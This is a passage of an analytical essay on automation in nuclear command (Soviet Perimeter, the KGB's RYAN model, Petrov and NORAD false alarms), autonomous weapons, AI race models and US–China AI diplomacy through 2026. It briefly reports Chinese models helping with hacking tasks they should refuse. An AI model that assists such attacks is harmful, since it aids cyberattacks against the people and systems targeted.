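Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them before they ordered retaliation, so they built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, which entered service in January 1985. According to Blair (1993), in a crisis the General Staff would send a message containing part of the codes that unlocked the missiles. The message would also activate a radio station whose instruments checked for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in communications with the General Staff. If they detected both, the station would transmit a launch order through a buried antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away. Rockets there would take off and broadcast the order to the nuclear forces.

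Accounts differ on how much Perimeter relied on human decisions. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out some mechanical steps and the rest was automatic. Valery Yarynich, who helped develop Perimeter, said it passed launch authority to the officers on duty in a bunker, which implies that they could have refused to launch.

Soviet engineers also considered a nuclear launch system that needed no human operator. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes interviews in which former officials contradicted one another about what happened to it. General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviet Union had halted the work because such systems were "too dangerous and unreliable". Others, including Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said it had deployed the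 automatic trigger but would switch it on only in a crisis. But Viktor Surikov, who had helped run a missile research institute, said the chief of the General Staff had rejected the automatic version on Korobushin's advice. If Surikov was right, a technical adviser persuaded the Soviet military leadership not to build a fully automatic system.

The United States also prepared for the death of its leaders. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach him. The Americans later built rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but a person had to start the process. Soviet officers, by contrast, received launch authority under Perimeter only in a crisis and, by most accounts, only after bombs had fallen. This difference fits the theory that autocrats distrust their officers, although Soviet leaders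 also had good reason to think their command posts were vulnerable.

Other Soviet automation gave leaders tighter control over nuclear weapons. Podvig (2025) describes an earlier arrangement in which missile crews had custody of the armed missiles and received launch orders over the military's ordinary communications. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that by the attempted coup of August 1991, the Soviet Union relied on a centralised, automatic launch control system for many of its newest weapons. Korobushin said that an order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds. Such a system takes decisions away from subordinates but leaves them with the ruler, so a ruler can favour it while refusing to let a machine start a war. It also makes everyone's safety depend on who holds power in the capital, which worried American experts during the coup.

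Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely. Yarynich argued that a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack proved real. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues more broadly that well-used automation could prevent accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. Whether more automation is more reckless therefore depends on which decision the machine makes and how thoroughly engineers have tested it.

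### RYAN's computer model

In 1981 the KGB made it a "main objective" not to miss an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by its chief, Yuri Andropov (National Security Archive, 2018). The resulting programme, RYAN, took its name from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". KGB officers abroad had to watch for signs of war, such as lights burning late in government offices.

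RYAN also used a computer model, described in a 1990 intelligence review by an advisory board to the US president. The model combined about 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors into a score for Soviet strength, with American strength fixed at 100. Soviet analysts considered a score of 60 reasonably safe, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45. Because the model measured relative power, it indicated Western intentions only if a much stronger United States would be tempted to attack.

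The human reports were no more reliable. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Like the Chinese officials who sent their leaders false good news about the harvest in 1958, these officers reported what their superiors wanted to hear, even though their news was bad.

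*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) recounts that in November 1983 the Soviet Union put some nuclear forces on higher readiness during Able Archer, a NATO exercise. The RYAN computer system's role is uncertain, because Soviet leaders had other reasons for alarm, including the American missiles about to arrive in West Germany. The system was dangerous because it made a political assumption look like a measurement, even though it had no power to order a launch.

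### Petrov and the American false alarms

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He later explained that a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

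Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. Korobushin's account suggests another safeguard remained, because commanders did not consider an attack confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. Even so, a false report would have reached a frightened leadership less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner.

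Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not filling in his logbook. He believed they could not reward him without blaming the people who had designed the system. The Soviet public learned of the incident only in the 1990s.

American warning computers had failed in a similar way. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a large Soviet attack because a training scenario had entered the live system. Fighter aircraft took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found no missiles. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced another false warning, and bomber crews started their engines. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) describes the network of command centres that received the false data. Their screens showed conflicting information,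 which helped officers recognise the error, but another false alarm followed three days later.

The press reported these alarms within days. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater published an investigation in October 1980, and Congress's audit agency published its own in 1981. NORAD moved its software testing to a separate site so that nobody would have to run exercises on the live computers. But the auditors had already criticised NORAD's computer programme in 1978, and publicity about the first alarm did not prevent the next two. As with the nuclear power industry, American openness did more to expose failures afterwards than to make officials act on the earlier warning.

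People stopped the alarms in both countries, but people do not always overrule a faulty machine, even in a democracy. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries mistook allied aircraft for enemy missiles and killed three airmen. Horowitz attributes this partly to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine over better evidence. He also cites experiments in which people with a mostly reliable automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it failed to report, and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

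### The 2024 statement and Russia

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Horowitz lists such a promise from every nuclear power recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty except Russia. Russia's published nuclear doctrine says that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, but this is not a pledge about AI. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in operation.

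In May 2026 Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, proposed extending the US–China understanding to Russia, Britain and France, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He considered a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. The 2024 statement does not rule out AI that detects missiles or advises leaders, and no outsider can verify that either country is keeping to it. In a reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sun also warned that the person nominally in control often has little chance to intervene.

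China is a useful test of the theory that rulers who distrust their officers will automate control of nuclear weapons. Xi replaced the leaders of the missile force in 2023, expelled a vice chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces in October 2025, and put the other vice chairman under investigation three months later. If distrust alone led rulers to automate, Xi would be a strong candidate. Yet he endorsed human control in 2024, and for decades China kept most of its warheads in storage, away from the missiles. The pledge constrains him little, since it leaves the decision with him and he could still automate the steps below that decision.

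Russia has a further reason to automate nuclear launches, or to pretend that it has. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. Some respondents read that a computer would launch the strike automatically, and others that people would control it. The automated threat made members of parliament nine percentage points more likely to support backing down. It made members of the public 13 points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out the strike, but on average it did not make the politicians more likely to believe this.

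Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that such a threat may be more credible from an autocrat known to distrust his army. They still think most leaders are unlikely to automate the use of nuclear weapons, because computers can malfunction, enemies can hack them and people tend to trust them too much. The idea also has supporters in democracies. In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an AI-based retaliation system for the United States, but in its 2022 nuclear review the Pentagon promised to keep a "human in the loop" for presidential decisions on nuclear use.

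The United States and Russia have also taken different approaches to uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles. In 2016 the American general in charge of nuclear bombers said he wanted people aboard the new B-21. Russia has developed Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo that Vladimir Putin said Russia had tested in October 2025. Horowitz notes that Russia's interest in such weapons may stem from its weaker conventional forces, so Poseidon does not show that authoritarian rule caused that interest.

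### Autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. China has supported a ban, but only on weapons that cannot be recalled after launch and that kill indiscriminately, according to CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022). Such a ban would not cover a drone that chose its own targets but could be switched off. The paper also reports that some retired Chinese military leaders described American principles on military AI as a bad-faith attempt to avoid negotiations.

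The United States does not ban autonomous weapons either. Its main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires senior officials to review certain types of autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it does not require a person to approve each attack, despite a common belief that it does. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* still described the directive as the Pentagon's overarching framework after the dispute with Anthropic became public in 2026.

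China's narrow definition permits almost any useful weapon, while the American directive permits most weapons after a review. The American process gives safety advisers a formal chance to object, but the same department writes the rules and grants the approvals. In February 2026, China and the United States both declined to sign a declaration on responsible military AI at an international summit in Spain.

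In the Ukraine war, jamming has done more than ideology to encourage the use of autonomous drones. A drone that loses its radio link can still hit its target if software guides the last part of the flight. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that such guidance had raised the success rate of Ukrainian attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. That June, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself. Both armies adopted autonomy quickly because both faced jamming, even though Ukraine had changed its president through a competitive election in 2019 and Russia had not held a competitive presidential election for decades. The published figures do not show how often either side's drones chose the wrong target.

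### Technical doubts in the Chinese military

Chinese military researchers openly discuss the faults of AI. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University examined 59 Chinese-language journal articles by defence specialists. Many of these specialists worried that AI systems were unreliable, hard to understand and easy to deceive, and that the Chinese military lacked good data to train them. Some feared that AI could accidentally escalate a conflict.

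In July 2025 PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, published a warning that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately. The writers called for research into the ethical and legal problems before armies used such robots. Western critics of autonomous weapons have raised similar concerns, but this warning appeared in a newspaper that senior Chinese officers read.

These articles count against the idea that fear silences all technical criticism in China. But criticising a type of technology is safer than criticising a particular weapon whose sponsors may outrank the writer. Commanders may also agree that AI is unreliable but conclude that China needs to develop it faster. A Chinese weapon that the military delayed or cancelled after a failed safety test would settle the matter, but no such case is publicly known.

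### How the United States has relaxed its standards

Khlaaf and West argue that American AI companies and defence officials use competition with China to justify weaker safety standards for military AI. Traditional safety engineering starts with a specific use and an acceptable failure rate. At the strictest level of a common scale, a safety function may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI developers tend to test a model's general abilities, which does not establish how often it will fail in a particular weapon or command post.

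Khlaaf and West's main example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up in 2023 to study generative AI. They write that it did not produce a framework based on traditional military safety practice, and that the Pentagon followed it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against operational use. The shift toward rapid experimentation began under Biden, so it cannot be attributed to one administration alone.

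In May 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon office that independently tests major weapons from 94 staff to about half that number, saying it duplicated other work. In his January 2026 AI strategy, he told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". By contrast, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommended that before militaries rely on AI for high-risk decisions, the systems undergo independent review and tests of how people use them.

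Khlaaf and West's argument best supports the claim that a democracy can lower its standards because it fears an authoritarian rival. They do not identify an accident that weaker standards caused or compare American practice with China's. The American testing office still publishes an annual report on weapons that perform badly, which lets Congress and the press see some of the results. China's military publishes nothing comparable, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has relaxed its own tests in response.

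## The race between the United States and China

Two rivals can push each other into risks that neither would take alone, whatever kind of government each has. To judge whether China's political system is responsible for any haste in its AI development, researchers need to know how much of that haste competition would produce by itself.

### Why a careful developer might hurry

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, and being more careful slows it down. The first to finish wins, unless its AI causes a disaster that ruins everyone. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, on a scale from 0, where it is as happy with a rival's safe win as with its own, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

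In a simplified example with invented numbers, two equally able countries are racing. The winner causes a disaster 5% of the time if it was careful and 20% of the time if it hurried. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a country that hurries against a careful rival has a 70% chance. For each country, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 minus enmity.

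If both countries are careful, each can expect 0.95 − 0.475 × enmity. A country that hurries alone can expect 0.56 from its own safe wins (70% × 80%) and 0.285 × (1 − enmity) from its rival's (30% × 95%), for a total of 0.845 − 0.285 × enmity. Hurrying alone therefore loses 0.105 through added danger and gains 0.19 × enmity because the rival wins less often, so a country does better by hurrying once enmity exceeds about 0.55.

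Against a rival that is already hurrying, the same calculation gives a threshold of only 0.28. Between 0.28 and 0.55, each country's best choice is to do whatever it expects the other to do. These are the results when enmity is 0.4:

| One country | Its rival | Value to the first country | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.76 | 5% |
| Hurried | Careful | 0.73 | 15.5% |
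| Careful | Hurried | 0.62 | 15.5% |
| Hurried | Hurried | 0.64 | 20% |

Both countries do best when both are careful, but if each expects the other to hurry, both will hurry and the chance of disaster will be four times as high. Above 0.55, each country hurries regardless of what it expects the other to do. Both would then gain from an agreement to be careful, if each could check that the other was keeping it.

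Armstrong and his co-authors also found that danger can increase as teams learn more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows its rival is close has more reason to skimp on safety. Disclosing a model's capabilities can therefore make a race more dangerous, unlike disclosing how carefully its developer tested it.

### Where the form of government could matter

This example doesn't depend on elections or censorship, but the form of government could still affect the result through enmity, leaders' estimates of the risk, or secrecy.

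A ruler who expects a victorious rival to overthrow him will have an enmity close to 1, but so may an elected leader who expects an authoritarian superpower to dominate the world. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) points out that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with a new American weapon, while Russia might. The difference comes from each country's relationship with the United States. A contest between countries with different political systems may raise enmity on both sides.

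Leaders can also misjudge the risk. Suppose engineers are afraid to report failed tests, so their government believes that hurrying causes disaster 10% of the time when the true figure is 20%. It will then hurry against a careful rival once enmity exceeds about 0.18, instead of 0.55. The information problem is most dangerous when it causes this mistake, but an elected leader who dismisses accurate warnings makes the same mistake. Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

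A country's secrecy mainly affects its rival. At an enmity of 0.4, a country should hurry if it thinks its rival is more than about 60% likely to be hurrying. Because Chinese companies publish so little about their safety tests, American leaders may reach that level of suspicion even if the companies are careful. Chinese leaders, by contrast, could read about OpenAI's decision to shelve a model and the break-ins during American tests.

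Drexel and Kelley's argument concerns authoritarian governments that become more reckless because they misjudge risk. An authoritarian government that hides its precautions may also make its rival more reckless, which could cause as much harm.

### Whether the side behind takes more risk

Drexel and Kelley argue that a challenger usually accepts more risk than the country it hopes to overtake. Stafford and colleagues built a model that shows when this would be true. The two countries in the model can wait and learn how to use the technology safely, unlike the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*.

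Each country has one of three levels of knowledge and some chance of moving up a level in every period. It then decides whether to deploy the technology and, if so, which version. A country at level 2 can deploy a powerful version that it barely understands or a weaker one that it understands better. Choosing the powerful version improves the country's chances of winning but raises the risk of a disaster. A country that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster, which gives both sides a reason to wait. A disaster lowers each country's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by an amount equal to enmity, which is always less than 1.

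A country at level 1 whose rival is at level 2 has only a weak version of AI, which it barely understands. Stafford and colleagues found that it will gamble on this version if enmity is high and the version has a reasonable chance of working. Otherwise it waits. When it does gamble, catching up can lower the overall risk of disaster, because the country can then deploy something equally capable more safely. They compare this to a running race, in which runners far behind give up but those a little closer know they can win only by cutting corners.

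If the challenger is reckless, the leader may also hurry, partly because winning first can prevent the challenger from causing a disaster.

The two models differ on how dangerous close races are. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when two teams know each other's abilities, the leader can be more careful the further ahead it is, so a close race is the most dangerous. In the later model, a close race can be safer than one with a moderate gap, because a team that catches up also understands the technology better. Which model fits AI depends on whether Chinese companies learn to control their AI systems as they learn to build more powerful ones.

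Democracies and countries in the lead have also taken such risks. Stafford and colleagues recall that physicists on the American atomic bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The United States pressed on partly because it feared that Germany was building a bomb too. Germany was in fact far behind, and it had surrendered two months before the first test in July 1945. During the same war, as the American military rushed from biplanes to jets, aviation accidents in the United States killed more than 15,000 people. The Soviet Union took comparable risks during the Cold War, when pathogens escaped several times from its biological weapons laboratories.

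The evidence from AI is mixed. Z.ai published no safeguard scores for GLM-5.2 but delayed GLM-5.3, which came close to the best American models at hacking. A company becoming more cautious as it catches up fits the model by Stafford and colleagues. A simpler explanation is that GLM-5.3 could do more damage, so Z.ai had more reason to be careful. In the model, each country is a single decision-maker seeking a strategic advantage, whereas Z.ai is a business competing for customers.

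### What the models imply for export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new restrictions also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

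In the model by Stafford and colleagues, such controls reduce the danger if they leave China too far behind to gain anything by taking risks, but they may increase it if China is hampered and still able to compete. The controls may also increase enmity between the two countries, which never lowers the risk in the model and often raises it.

China currently looks like a capable challenger, since GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best American models at hacking. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in making chips. If computing power becomes more important than clever engineering, the gap between American and Chinese models could grow.

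Export controls have a clear advantage over haste because they slow China without requiring American developers to skip any tests. But a national lead makes AI safer only if developers use the extra time for safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another, so each may hurry even when China is far behind. The shortage of chips in China also encourages Chinese companies to publish their models' weights.

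Stafford and colleagues warn against treating their results as simple advice to widen or close the gap. They think reducing enmity may work better. In their model, they assume that each country knows how advanced the other is and that one can win decisively. China's secrecy makes the first assumption doubtful, and a race in which new models appear every few months may never have a winner.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

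American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two presidents agreed that November to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but their governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years after Geneva, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

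The United States and China agreed to start a new AI dialogue when Trump visited China in May 2026. Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals, and could begin within four to eight weeks. It began that September, when the two sides held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation process during trade talks in the United States, according to China's Commerce Ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

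On 20 September in Manhattan, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the United States and China alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal.

Trump and Xi accepted the idea later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. According to the two governments' nearly identical accounts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries would discuss the risks and benefits of AI, hold another exchange by November and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the technology "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI, and the Chinese government called it AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but the summit produced no major breakthrough,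 according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent sounded more ambitious in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to share their best methods of testing advanced models before release. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

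The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that their disputes over chips and export controls remained.

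Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He first spoke of "any military decisions" but then of "no major military operation" beginning without a human. Under the second wording, a drone could choose its own targets once a person had approved the operation. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

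Other governments have tried to agree on safeguards without the United States and China. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The call cannot settle the race between the United States and China because neither signed it, but leading American companies have made a public promise.

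Xi has publicly shown more interest in shared safeguards than Trump has. This is only weak evidence that China would be more careful, because a country that is behind has more to gain from rules that slow the country ahead.

### Whether talks can reduce the risk

Sceptics doubt that China would negotiate in good faith, and they can point to a 2015 agreement in which Xi and Barack Obama promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets through hacking. Three years later Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China was breaking it. An alert channel would also be useless if China didn't answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

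A channel for sharing AI warnings between Beijing and Washington could fail even if Beijing is sincere. China's government can pass on a warning only if it hears of the problem, and its reporting system failed in Wuhan at the start of the Covid-19 outbreak. An engineer who fears punishment for reporting a failure won't be more willing to report it because Beijing might tell Washington. The American government also relies on companies to tell it about incidents, mostly through voluntary promises and state laws.

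Even insincere talks may be useful. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. But Chinese negotiators who suspect this is the purpose have good reason to say little.

Several Chinese scholars favour narrow technical cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She proposes exchanges on how to evaluate models, shared definitions of risks, simulated AI emergencies, and a channel for communicating about incidents. She also warns that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. The channel could prevent this mistake without either side having to reveal how its best models work.

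Sharing tests would also help leaders who underestimate the danger. In the worked example, a government that learned the risk of hurrying was 20% instead of 10% would hurry only if enmity were much greater.

Sharing ways to make powerful systems safer may not reduce the danger, because countries may respond by deploying systems they would otherwise have held back. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with enmity at 0.3, both countries deploy their most capable version at every stage if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, neither country deploys that version until it has mastered the technology. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. When enmity is high, countries are more willing to deploy risky systems anyway, so making those systems safer is more likely to help.

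Chinese experts also object to how the United States uses the word "security". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May 2026 that AI security "should not become an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. She said China would not accept rules that the United States had defined alone. Chinese diplomats had made a similar complaint in Geneva. The Chinese government also wants the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance, and Xinhua reported that a foreign ministry spokesman repeated this position in September.

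The complaint that safety is a cover for a blockade is partly justified. American officials want to stay ahead, and the November restrictions on rented computing power applied to civilian companies as well as the military. But a policy can serve both safety and competition. China's own draft export controls cite misuse of AI and would also keep valuable technology from foreigners. The complaint also does not address the evidence that Chinese models help with hacking tasks they should refuse.

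Keeping chip controls out of the alert proposal made agreement easier, but it left China's main complaint unaddressed. The November restrictions could also make further cooperation harder. Analysts thought the restrictions would test the countries' fragile détente, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

### How the claim can justify haste

The belief that China will be reckless is also used to argue that the United States should move quickly. In the interview in which he praised the agreement on military AI, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported.

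In the worked example, a mistaken belief that China is hurrying can become true. At an enmity of 0.4, two careful countries have no reason to change. But if American leaders become convinced that China is hurrying, they will hurry. Chinese leaders will respond by hurrying as well, which the Americans will take as proof that they were right. Xiao similarly criticizes the "AI race" narrative, which she thinks increases mistrust and weakens incentives for safety.

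The worry may be correct even though it is convenient for American companies, and Chinese developers have published little that would disprove it. If China will hurry whatever the United States does, the Americans cannot prevent a race by being careful alone. In the example, being careful would cut the chance of disaster from 20% to 15.5%, but it would also cut the Americans' chance of winning from 50% to 30%. Leaders who greatly fear a Chinese victory might reasonably refuse that exchange. People in other countries, who may care less about who wins, would have more reason to want the Americans to be careful.

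But the United States can sometimes stay ahead without skipping tests. It can protect its lead with chip controls and better security against theft. Testing also takes less time than those who argue for speed suggest. OpenAI released a successor to the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only about a month after the planned date, and a four-month lead is long enough to allow for that delay.
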